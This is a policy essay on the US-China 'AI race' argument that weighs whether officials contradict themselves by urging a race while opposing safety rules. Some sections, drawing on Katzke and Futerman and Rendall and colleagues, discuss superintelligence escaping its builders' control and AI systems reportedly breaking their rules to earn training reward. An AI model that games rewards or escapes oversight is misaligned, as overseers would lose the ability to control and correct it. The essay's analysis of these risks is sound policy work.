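*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the ideas that witnesses and senators shared. Under that heading it discusses testimony by Christina Montgomery of IBM, who asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and leave "the technology itself" alone. In 2024, a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned more bluntly that California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release, would "let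 China take the lead on AI".

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. In March OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in them, with at least one in every policy proposal, including a request to loosen copyright limits on training data. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Supporters argued that without the ban the country would lose to China.

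In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the reasoning behind such proposals the "Regulation Sacrifice", which he describes as the view that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Of the four contests, only a race to AGI that ends in a rapid takeoff could make a month nearly that valuable.

The Trump administration kept the language of a race but changed much of the strategy. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the new priority as exporting the American stack, whereas Washington had previously tried to protect its lead in chips. Transformer points out that the case for cutting off China's chip supply weakens once AGI is no longer the goal. By then, the race argument had supported both restricting and expanding sales.

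Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Many people who used the China argument stood to gain from it, which is a good reason to check their claims about China but does not show that they were wrong.

### What China is trying to do

Most of the researchers Transformer interviewed think China is not in a race to AGI. The AI Plus plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Chinese planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may just mean AI that is useful in many industries.

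The government's actions suggest the same. It has not centralized the country's computing power, a step Transformer describes as necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Graylin estimates that China spends $50 billion to $80 billion a year on AI, compared with more than $1 trillion in the United States.

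On the other side, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Low spending is also weak evidence about what China wants, because American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. A secret program would not appear in a published plan, though one on the American scale would need enormous data centers, which are hard to hide.

Graylin adds that China regulates its AI companies more heavily than the United States or Europe does. He says the government has checked 700 or 800 models before release and that developers are liable for harm. This counts against the common claim that China would race ahead without rules if America slowed down. But he also says the checks cover political messaging as well as safety, so the number of models checked overstates how much China regulates safety in the sense American advocates mean.

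Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance and works with Transformer's writers on the subject, goes further. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the race for global dominance largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West. He writes that the actual race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

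The cautious version has better support. Beijing could change its mind, and Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that American talk of a race might cause it to, as do Rendall and colleagues. There are already hints of an effect. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

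### Who changed meaning and who did not

Sacks used several meanings of the race in one talk, at an Amazon cloud conference in Washington on 10 June 2025. He said that losing the race would have a big military impact and "alter the balance of power in the world", as MeriTalk reported. He then said the country needed the most computing power, ideally with "a large compute differential between the United States and China". That is a sensible goal in a race to AGI or a military contest, but he described winning in terms of sales. If American technology made up 80 percent of global compute in five years, he said, "that means that we won". CIO Dive reported him adding that if Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, had 80 percent of the market, "that means we lost".

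These two tests can conflict. An American chip in a Chinese data center adds to the American share of global compute, but it also narrows the gap between the two countries. Sacks was aware of this conflict, since he said in the same talk that he did not want advanced chips going to adversaries. The conflict became the center of the later dispute over chip sales. In Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, he resolved it by geography, saying that restricting China made sense but that America should "win the rest of the world".

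Sacks's later remarks were less specific. On 6 October 2025 he told Bloomberg Television that he was a "China hawk" and wanted to do everything possible to win (Bloomberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance*). In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could lose America the race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). Pessimism among Americans would most directly slow adoption at home, since foreign buyers have little reason to care how Americans feel about AI.

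Wang's advertisement also mixes meanings of the race. *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that he took out a full page in the Washington Post on 21 January 2025, the day after the inauguration, to tell Trump that "America must win the AI war". The accompanying letter, published by Scale AI, begins with a "new kind of technological arms race", but its main statistic is about adoption. Wang claimed that China's government spends about ten times as much as the American government on putting AI to use. He asked for cheaper energy, for federal agencies to be ready for AI by 2027, and for more public money to go to data, which is his company's business. Although his statement is the most warlike of these, he also asked the government to develop standards for testing frontier models, a kind of testing that others opposed in the name of the race.

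Krishnan was more consistent. In August 2025 he said winning meant the largest possible market share, and he gave the same answer when Axios asked him in September. He cited national security as one reason for wanting market share, but he still measured winning by market share.

Sacks can be read the same way. Perhaps he measures the race by market share and cares about it because of the balance of power. Sales pay for research, and armies eventually use some of what the research produces. This view is coherent, but it needs an estimate of how much power a country loses when it loses sales. If the American share fell from 80% to 60%, that would clearly hurt Nvidia's shareholders, but the effect on a war over Taiwan is much less clear. Neither man gave such an estimate in these remarks.

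Trump has been the hardest to place. In 2026 he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is compatible with all four contests.

### The case that the contest is real

People who say there is an AI race with China can accept most of what the China researchers say, because those researchers mainly dispute one version of the claim, that China is racing to build AGI. A government that wants AI for its factories, exports and army is still a competitor, even if it never tries to build AGI.

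The market-share race has the clearest evidence. Graylin, who rejects the idea of a race to AGI, says that developers around the world have made about 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. He also describes a Chinese food delivery company that trained a very large model entirely on Huawei chips and came close to the best open models. Axios argued in July 2025 that language and culture would stop America and its allies from ever simply switching to Chinese suppliers. That may be true of allied governments, but it is less convincing for a programmer who wants a free model, or for countries in Africa and Southeast Asia that are friendly with both powers. A 2025 article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) reported that China was embedding models in ports and power grids across Belt and Road countries.

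Adoption could matter even more. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, said he worried about Chinese AI in war, but more about the economic power it would bring. In remarks that the blog Awesome Capital (2025) reposted, he imagined China offering free doctors and tutors to the whole planet by 2030 and using them to spread its political philosophy. The date seems early, and Khosla has money at stake. But the influence he describes is plausible, and China could gain it with models that are good and cheap, even if they are not the best.

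On AGI, defenders have to argue from uncertainty. They can say that several capable Chinese companies want to build it, whatever Beijing plans, and that the government barely noticed DeepSeek before R1 made it famous. Beijing might take over such a company's work once it saw the value. These arguments support watching China closely and protecting American models from theft, but they are weaker support for a crash program, which might push Beijing to start racing for AGI.

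The military contest is the hardest to dismiss, because it assumes little more than that China will act as large states normally do. Triolo objects that the companies building China's best models are civilian and have little or no connection to its army. But most of America's leading AI companies started out as civilian too, and by early 2025 OpenAI, Google and Meta had loosened their rules on military use.

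## The charge of inconsistency, premise by premise

Written out in full, the consistency critique has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An official holds that frontier AI will not soon be powerful enough to need safety rules.
2. He also holds that falling behind China in AI would soon be a national disaster.
3. The powers that would make falling behind a disaster, in war, hacking and science, would also make severe harm from American systems possible.
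4. So he must give up one of his two claims or explain the difference.

The first two premises describe what the official believes, but the third is the critic's own, and the official can reject it. The charge also requires "soon" to mean roughly the same period in both of his claims, because he can consistently expect AI to be harmless for three years and decisive in twenty.

The argument also depends on the easily overlooked premise that safety rules would prevent enough harm to justify them. An official can accept that American AI might do terrible damage and still oppose a law because he thinks it wouldn't help. That belief explains the difference between his positions, and the dispute is then over whether he is right.

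### Contradiction, uneven standards and emphasis

A logical contradiction is a pair of claims that cannot both be true. An official would contradict himself if he said that no AI system will be able to shut down a power grid before 2030, and also that China might use AI to shut down the American grid in 2029. To prove a contradiction, a critic needs two statements by the same person, about the same period, that use the important words in the same sense. Politicians rarely give dates or say exactly what the AI would do, so a contradiction is hard to prove.

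Someone can avoid contradiction and still apply an uneven standard of evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that some model will be able to shut down a grid within five years. If that chance is enough to justify a national effort to stay ahead of China, it also seems enough to justify testing American models for the same ability. He could still object that the tests would be useless or very expensive, but not that the danger is speculative. To prove an uneven standard, a critic has to show that the official accepts a kind of evidence, such as a forecast or a historical analogy, when it supports the race and rejects the same kind when it supports safety rules.

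An official may also have one sensible view and stress different parts of it to different audiences. In a discussion published by Brookings, a participant named Edelman said some people in both countries use the race as the animating element of whatever they are working on. A critic could prove that an official shifts emphasis by comparing what he told investors, generals and legislators, ideally alongside a private statement of his whole view. Everyone does this to some extent, but it becomes misleading when the part left out would have changed the audience's mind, for example if a senator heard that AGI was far off but not that models were getting better at hacking.

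### Scott Alexander's dilemma

The best-known version of the critique is older than the second Trump administration. In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander responded to people who oppose delaying AI because China might win.

Alexander first supposes that AI is a normal transformative technology, no more important than electricity, cars or computers. Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race, but his descendants did not rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota and Tesla are now just as important as the companies they founded. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates made fortunes from computers, but chip manufacturing is centered in Taiwan. Alexander argues that the balance of power stayed about the same in each case, so it makes little sense to say that any country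 won.

The clearest exception is nuclear weapons. Alexander thinks the nuclear race mattered because the technology was binary. A country that fell behind on stealth bombers had slightly worse planes, but a country without nuclear weapons had nothing that could destroy even half a city. He expects AI to resemble the bomber in nearly every scenario, since a country two years behind would still have AI, just a worse model.

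AI would be binary only in a very fast takeoff, in which a system passes some threshold and improves itself almost without limit. If America were six months behind China at that point, China could have fusion power and starships by the next morning. Winning would matter enormously, but so would alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, because nobody would have time to correct a system that became vastly more capable overnight. Alexander says everyone he knows who believes in such a takeoff is also a doomer.

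Alexander therefore accuses many people of wanting "to have it both ways". They say alignment doesn't matter because AI is just another technology, and then say there is no time for alignment because America has to win. But a delay is acceptable if AI is an ordinary technology. Skipping alignment is reckless if AI leads to superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly everything. Alexander was skeptical of very fast takeoffs because he thought a shortage of computing power would slow them down.

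The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks because Alexander sets a high bar for winning, roughly that the winner changes the world's balance of power. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that when the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Sacks wrote that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet". The internet is an ordinary technology in Alexander's sense, and American companies did take a large share of its profits. So a country can win an ordinary technology if winning means selling most of it.

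AI may not follow the same path as the internet. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI products have few network effects, meaning that they don't become much more useful as more people join. Network effects kept people on the big American social networks, but an AI user can switch to a cheaper model without persuading friends to move.

The dilemma also leaves out technologies in between. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten described one defense of the race, which is that AI is a military technology and countries naturally race for military technologies. The commenter thought this mostly wrong, but Alexander conceded that AI might tip the balance of a badly timed war. According to an opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation, neither the White House nor the Politburo expects superintelligence, and both treat AI as something like "nuclear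 weapons for cyber, bio and intel".

That position avoids Alexander's dilemma, because a race for such a technology could be urgent without any takeoff. But it is still open to the consistency critique, because governments guard nuclear weapons closely even though the weapons have no goals, and a technology whose uses in hacking and biology make it resemble them is a natural candidate for safety rules.

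### The case for racing to superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, develop the second half of the dilemma much further. They accept the assumptions of people who want America to race to superintelligence and try to show that these make the race extremely dangerous. The main assumption is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They think this requires the AI's abilities to improve very suddenly.

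A system that can defeat every other military can also defeat the military of the country that built it, so losing control of it would be a catastrophe. The sudden improvement assumed here also makes losing control more likely, because it leaves little time to check whether the old methods of control still work. Even if the government kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup far easier. China might also attack American data centers before the system was finished. Rendall and colleagues argue that leaders who consider superintelligence science fiction are less likely to start a war to prevent it, though they are also more likely to underestimate the danger of losing control.

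Racing may still be rational in some cases. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cared only about national survival would then race. But Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement both sides could verify would be better than either option.

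The example shows how someone can consistently support a race and take the danger seriously, and why such a person should want safety work. If testing cut the 10% risk to 5% without making China more likely to arrive first, America would be better off by its own standards. An official who reasoned this way would have to reject the first premise of the consistency critique, because he would be admitting that American AI was dangerous.

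Other writers question how much winning the race is worth. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, asks what America would do if it reached AGI a year before China. It could try to hack Chinese AI programs, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy a year of fast growth before China caught up. Someone who would do none of the first three should explain why a one-year lead is worth so much. AI Impacts compares AI developers to chess champions at an event where all the prizes may be for checkers. The developers are certainly racing, but racing may not serve even their own interests.

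These arguments apply to people who expect superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to build it from the more common American aim of keeping a general technological lead, which they say need not involve such a race. Krishnan's contest for market share is not a race to build superintelligence, so the arguments do not apply to it.

### Who has made the charge

The argument at the start of this section combines parts that critics have published. Nobody appears to have published the whole argument against Sacks and Krishnan by name.

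Alexander supplied the structure of the charge, but he wrote two years before the statements in question. Kokotajlo called the two men's claims about progress deranged or dishonest, which is a charge about truth and sincerity rather than consistency. Mowshowitz came closer when he complained that people dismiss the prospect of AGI within a very short period and then make policy as though it were decades away. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, published in July 2026, Marcus accepted that China was closing the gap but denied that American regulation was the reason. He did not accuse Sacks of inconsistency.

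Arbel and Tokson come closest to making the full charge against the administration as a whole. They argue that a lead in AI is worth having but is much like a lead in any other competitive industry, so the government should weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as it does for medicines or cars. They accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but argue that building it before anyone can reliably align it would be "collective suicide with extra steps". They conclude that in either case the race gives no reason to abandon safety rules. They do not discuss the claim that AI progress is slow, so their article covers only the race half of the critique.

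### Did the officials deny that AI needs safety rules?

The first premise does not describe some officials' views well. Sacks denied that a takeoff was under way, but he never said that AI was harmless. In his July 2026 post he wanted America to win "while addressing risks in a targeted way". Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's request for a process written into law. Sacks may have used "targeted" to mean rules against particular crimes, voluntary tests, or something else. A fairer version of the premise is the narrower but still substantial claim that AI will not soon be powerful enough to need general legal duties for frontier developers.

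Krishnan spoke only about AGI. The critic has to infer his view of less general models from his opposition to safety rules, but Krishnan could oppose those rules for other reasons.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, does not fit the premise. When he ordered the military to put AI into a range of its systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Arbel and Tokson. He was openly accepting one danger to avoid another. In the Washington Examiner's *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate*, a commentator made the same choice. He wrote that licensing and other restraints are normal for a technology that "can easily get out of control", but that China's progress means these are not normal times. Neither man contradicted himself, though both may be badly wrong about the risks.

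One defense of the administration is that different people made the two claims, and this works for the administration in general. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and it would be unfair to blame Krishnan for that. Officials can support one policy for incompatible reasons without any of them being confused. But the policy still needs at least one good reason, and incompatible reasons make it hard to tell which one the government would defend.

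The defense fails for Sacks, whose August 2025 post contains both claims. He had warned only two months earlier that AI could change the world's balance of power.

### Would falling behind soon be a disaster?

The second premise applies only to officials who think that losing would be very bad and could happen soon. Vance's language is strong enough to fit, and so is a warning by Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, that a country behind on AI will "fall behind everywhere". Schumer's warning also shows that the claim is not confined to one party. Krishnan's contest for market share fits less well, since few people would call lost sales alone a national disaster.

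Jensen Huang of Nvidia has rejected the second premise. The Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* reported with disapproval that he told CNN it "does not matter" whether America or China gets there first. Huang wants to sell chips in China, so he has an obvious reason to say this. But someone who thinks that AI is not especially dangerous and that coming second is tolerable has a consistent view.

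Historical support for the fear of coming second is mixed. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first, but that it is less clear whether coming second mattered much in the Cold War. A lead of a few years is worth most to a country already at war and willing to use the weapon.

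Officials can reasonably reply that a race can be urgent today even if its results are far away, because data centers and power plants take years to build. A country that starts building them only once AI decides wars will be too late. This reply removes the apparent conflict between slow progress and an urgent race, since officials no longer have to say that anything dramatic will happen soon.

The same reply supports early work on safety rules, since those also take years to prepare. If officials may plan data centers for AI that does not exist yet, they need a further reason to reject proposals for testing it. That reason may be that nobody can write sensible rules for unknown systems, but people also design data centers before they know which models will run in them, and they change the plans as they learn more.

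### Do the same powers create the danger?

The third premise is plausible for some capabilities, most of all hacking, and weak for others. If a model could help China break into American networks, a similar American model could help a criminal do the same, whether he stole, rented or downloaded it. The premise is also partly plausible for science. AI that speeds up biology might help someone design a dangerous virus, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that new biological weapons would favor attackers over defenders.

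Military competition gives the premise more mixed support. Software that picks out tanks in satellite images could help win a battle, but it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe at home. Competition for market share hardly supports the premise at all, since a translation service can earn billions abroad without being able to do much harm. The critique therefore depends on which contest an official has in mind, and it works best against someone who talks about national security.

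Officials can also reply that powerful technology can be controllable. A fighter jet is powerful, but its pilot controls it. Sacks made a similar argument when he remarked that models could not set their own objectives. If he was right, that is a good reason to doubt that a model will turn against its developers, but a person could still give an obedient model a terrible objective. Models are also not guaranteed to obey. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence from 2026 that AI systems had knowingly broken the rules meant to constrain them when doing so would earn a reward in training.

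A rival's misuse also differs from one's own accident. China might use AI against America on purpose, while an American company would presumably try to avoid disaster. It is reasonable to fear an enemy's missiles more than a friend's, but no sensible government would therefore ignore the safety of its own. Arbel and Tokson compare using an unaligned superintelligence to stockpiling nuclear weapons before anyone has worked out how to prevent accidental detonation.

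The evidence does not show that Sacks or Krishnan contradicted himself, because neither said precisely enough what AI would be able to do and when. Krishnan is easier to defend because he measured the race by sales. There is a fairly good case that Sacks used an uneven standard. He rejected forecasts of a takeoff because the evidence in August 2025 did not match them, which is a reasonable test. He did not apply a similar test to his own forecast that losing the race would change the global balance of power, and he gave no estimate to support it.

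### The same charge against the laboratories

The officials' defenders can point out that their opponents look inconsistent too. The companies building frontier models are the easiest to accuse, since several of their leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic while building it as fast as they can.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, notes that both Altman and Amodei say democracies must develop AGI before authoritarian states do. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei as hoping that a coalition of democracies would use AI for "robust military superiority". Axios reported that by July 2026 chief executives were saying they could not slow down because China would catch up.

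Alexander's essay contains the usual defense, that if somebody is going to build a dangerous technology, it is better for a careful company to build it first. This is coherent, but it depends on each company being right about how careful it is. If five companies race because each believes it is the most careful, at least four are wrong, and all five have made the race faster.

The laboratories' position still differs from the one the critique attributes to officials. The laboratories say AI is both powerful and dangerous, so they accept the third premise. Amodei told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with companies governing themselves and preferred thoughtful regulation (Fortune, 2026). His request for rules is consistent with the danger he describes, though one can doubt that he should be building the technology.

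OpenAI's record is more awkward because it also cited the race when arguing against copyright limits. A company can want both safety tests and looser copyright law without contradicting itself. But if it cites the race whenever a rule would cost it money, people have good reason to suspect a double standard.

### The own goal of the safety advocates

Advocates of AI safety face a different accusation, that they helped start the race they now complain about. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who predicted AGI within two or three years wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. He says their predictions gave the companies free publicity and encouraged the White House to think that language models were vital to national survival.

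His main example is the dispute between Hegseth and Anthropic. By Marcus's account, Amodei resisted the use of his company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones without a human in control. Hegseth turned to Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive partly because of hype that the doomers had made worse.

The AI Now Institute had already argued, similarly, that warnings about extinction make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage the idea that America must keep dangerous tools away from China. It saw this logic in the increasingly aggressive export controls. Some officials' careers are consistent with this argument. Transformer mentions Jason Matheny, who researched existential risk at Oxford before he worked for the National Security Commission on AI.

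The accusation partly fits the Biden years, when officials did worry about imminent AGI. It fits Sacks and Krishnan much less well, since they said predictions of imminent AGI were wrong and wanted a race anyway. Fear of a Chinese lead also goes back to 2017, long before most people had heard a forecast of AGI by 2027. Marcus offers no direct evidence of what persuaded Hegseth.

Even if Marcus is right, the advocates' mistake was about politics, and their beliefs are still consistent. They think that AI will soon be very powerful, that this is dangerous and that governments should be careful. Their warning could be true even if it had harmful effects.

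Obsolete called their mood after GPT-5 a near contradiction because they were relieved that AGI seemed further away but frustrated that policy was getting worse. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. It is easy to hold both views, since a less urgent problem still needs planning.

### Skeptics who want regulation

Some people call AI overhyped and want governments to regulate it. Sacks could ask them why anyone needs rules for a technology that doesn't work.

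One answer is that technology can be dangerous because it is unreliable. Marcus worries that governments will put error-prone models into weapons and start a war by accident. The AI Now Institute complains that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing while existing systems already affect people's lives. It cites a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. A skeptic can accept that result and still want rules for software that wrongly denies someone a loan, since the harm comes from wide use and poor judgment.

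This answer covers only some rules. A skeptic who said that models were useless at biology and then demanded laws against AI-designed viruses would need to explain why those laws were necessary. He could say that models may improve, which is roughly Marcus's position. Marcus thinks society should work much harder on safety because even 10 to 20 years "is not a lot".

Most of these skeptics also avoid the second premise. Marcus thinks the race with China is overplayed, because both countries will have their own language models whatever happens. So he does not have to explain why a weak technology needs a national mobilization.

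### Why the countercharge does not settle the matter

Sacks would still have to explain why AI is important enough for a national race but not for general safety rules, even if every laboratory were hypocritical, the safety advocates had hurt their own cause and the skeptics were muddled.

The countercharge gives people reason to distrust some evidence. If companies exaggerate their models' powers to attract investors, nobody should take their warnings on trust. But the critique does not have to rely on those warnings, because independent researchers can test whether a model can break into a browser.

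Suspicion of the companies also weakens the case for the race. In July 2025, Axios reported that the demand to beat China was coming largely from inside the industry, which had direct access to the White House through Sacks. An official who dismisses the industry's warnings as salesmanship should be at least as careful with its claims about China.

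## First reconciliation: AI as an important but ordinary technology

Sacks could reconcile his two positions by comparing AI to electricity, which changed nearly every industry and made some countries much richer than others. On this view, AI is already useful enough to reshape an economy. It improves steadily, people stay in charge of it, and the countries that gain most are those that use it and sell it to others. An official who believes this can call imminent AGI a distraction and still want to beat China.

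### How useful AI is and how fast it improves

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate how capable AI is from how fast it is improving. Suppose everyone in a country works 40 hours a week, an AI model saves each user two of those hours, and the model never improves again. If one worker in ten uses it, the country saves 0.5% of its working time. If six in ten use it, the country saves 3%. If output rises in proportion, then in a $30 trillion economy, about the size of America's, this wider use raises the annual gain from $150 billion to $900 billion without any progress in AI.

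A rival country with the same model, but only two users in every ten workers, saves 1%, which puts it behind by 2% of output. Even a model that doubles in ability every month has almost no economic effect while nobody uses it. So someone who says that AI is improving slowly has not said how much it is already worth.

Once everyone in the example uses the model, the country saves 5% and the gains stop. After that, AI will keep changing the economy only if models improve or people find new uses for the old ones.

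### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They mean that AI is a tool and will remain one for the foreseeable future, and that governments should treat it as one. Dean Ball, the Action Plan's organizing author, commented on drafts of the essay, though that does not show he agreed with it.

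Their argument separates three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Then people and companies adopt the products, and use gradually spreads through society, which economists call diffusion. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example from software. The language model is the invention, a code editor with AI built in is the product, and the early adopters are individuals who use it to make simple apps for themselves. Most of AI's benefits and harms come from its use, so invention can advance quickly while the economy hardly changes.

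Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complicated models can fail in ways that testers miss. A sepsis-detection tool from the health-records company Epic seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

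Organizations also change slowly when the stakes are lower. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity had a similar start. The historian Paul David found that its productivity benefits were hard to find in the statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people.

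Useful products can take a long time to develop too. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but that took more than two decades because each round put people on real roads at risk. Test scores can make a system look closer to practical use than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that result is very little evidence of whether it could practice law.

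In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, even if invention becomes arbitrarily fast, so they were puzzled when GPT-5's disappointing launch brought them new readers. In a guide on their newsletter of the same name, they wrote that anyone GPT-5 had nudged toward their view possibly did not "quite understand the thesis". An official who concludes from one weak release that AI is ordinary is making a different and worse argument.

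### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

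Such surveys measure how many people use AI, not how long they use it, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the 40% figure. The AI Futures Project answers that a few minutes of use can matter. A White House aide could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session, and some reporters suspected this had happened in April 2025, though the government denied it.

The group's better argument is that only a few adopters matter for a takeoff: the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and they can use a new model before anyone else. If AI speeds up their research, slow adoption by hospitals won't affect the takeoff. The military also moved sooner than the group had forecast. The Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in 2025, a step *AI 2027* had forecast for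 late 2026.

The group also doubts that learning from the real world must be slow. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months. If self-driving cars take two decades, it may be because current AI needs far more data than people do, and researchers might fix that.

METR's later finding that AI had sped up progress inside Anthropic supports the point about companies. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that faster invention doesn't necessarily mean faster economic change, and Naam's evidence about messy office work supports this. But that argument cannot show that a takeoff inside an AI company is unlikely. Separately, they expect self-improvement to be gradual because AI developers already rely heavily on AI and will probably automate more of the work bit by bit. The AI Futures Project accepts that progress will be gradual in this sense, but points out that exponential growth has no jumps and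 can still be extremely fast.

The two groups also disagree about how to respond to an uncertain danger. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, which everyone knows is possible. The AI Futures Project replies that people made the same argument about COVID in early 2020, when nobody had proved that the virus would spread as easily outside China. The reply gives a convincing reason not to wait for proof, but it does not show how likely misalignment is or how much a government should spend to prevent it.

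In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, and that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as they do. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed it within the next decade.

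Their disagreement is mainly about dates. The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median estimates for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon. The joint statement quotes Narayanan and Kapoor admitting that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. An official who adopts their view should therefore want to know what is happening inside the AI companies.

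### Why ordinary technology can still decide national power

If AI spreads slowly, the countries that spread it fastest may gain a large advantage. Jeffrey Ding explained this theory in an interview published by EIG (2024), a policy research group. It concerns general-purpose technologies, which improve many industries at once. AI is a more general technology than electric vehicles, which have essentially one use, transport. Advances in AI will transform electric vehicles, but advances in electric vehicles are not transforming AI.

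According to Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), Ding thinks a country's economic power depends less on inventing a major technology first than on applying it broadly. He told ChinaTalk that past advances often took four or five decades to spread through society.

One of his main historical cases is America's rise between 1870 and 1914. Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but American manufacturers were better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. America also trained a broad base of mechanical engineers who could use them. This fits the theory, but America also had a huge domestic market and plenty of raw materials, so it is hard to tell how much of its rise came from diffusion.

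The early car industry followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. CSIS's *It’s Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption Gap* recounts that French and German carmakers replaced the tiller with the steering wheel and greatly improved the carburetor. But Europe had few suitable roads, and companies such as Daimler built less than one car per worker. Cars stayed expensive, so the engineering lead produced only a niche market. The car is not a general-purpose technology by Ding's test, so the example shows more about how an inventor can lose a market than about what makes a country powerful.

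Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, apply Ding's argument to China and think it may be years ahead in deployment. They report that China has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. DeepSeek's models are in 260 Chinese hospitals. But port cranes and factory robots can work without anything like a frontier model, so the figures are good evidence that China automates quickly but weaker evidence that its companies get more out of the newest AI.

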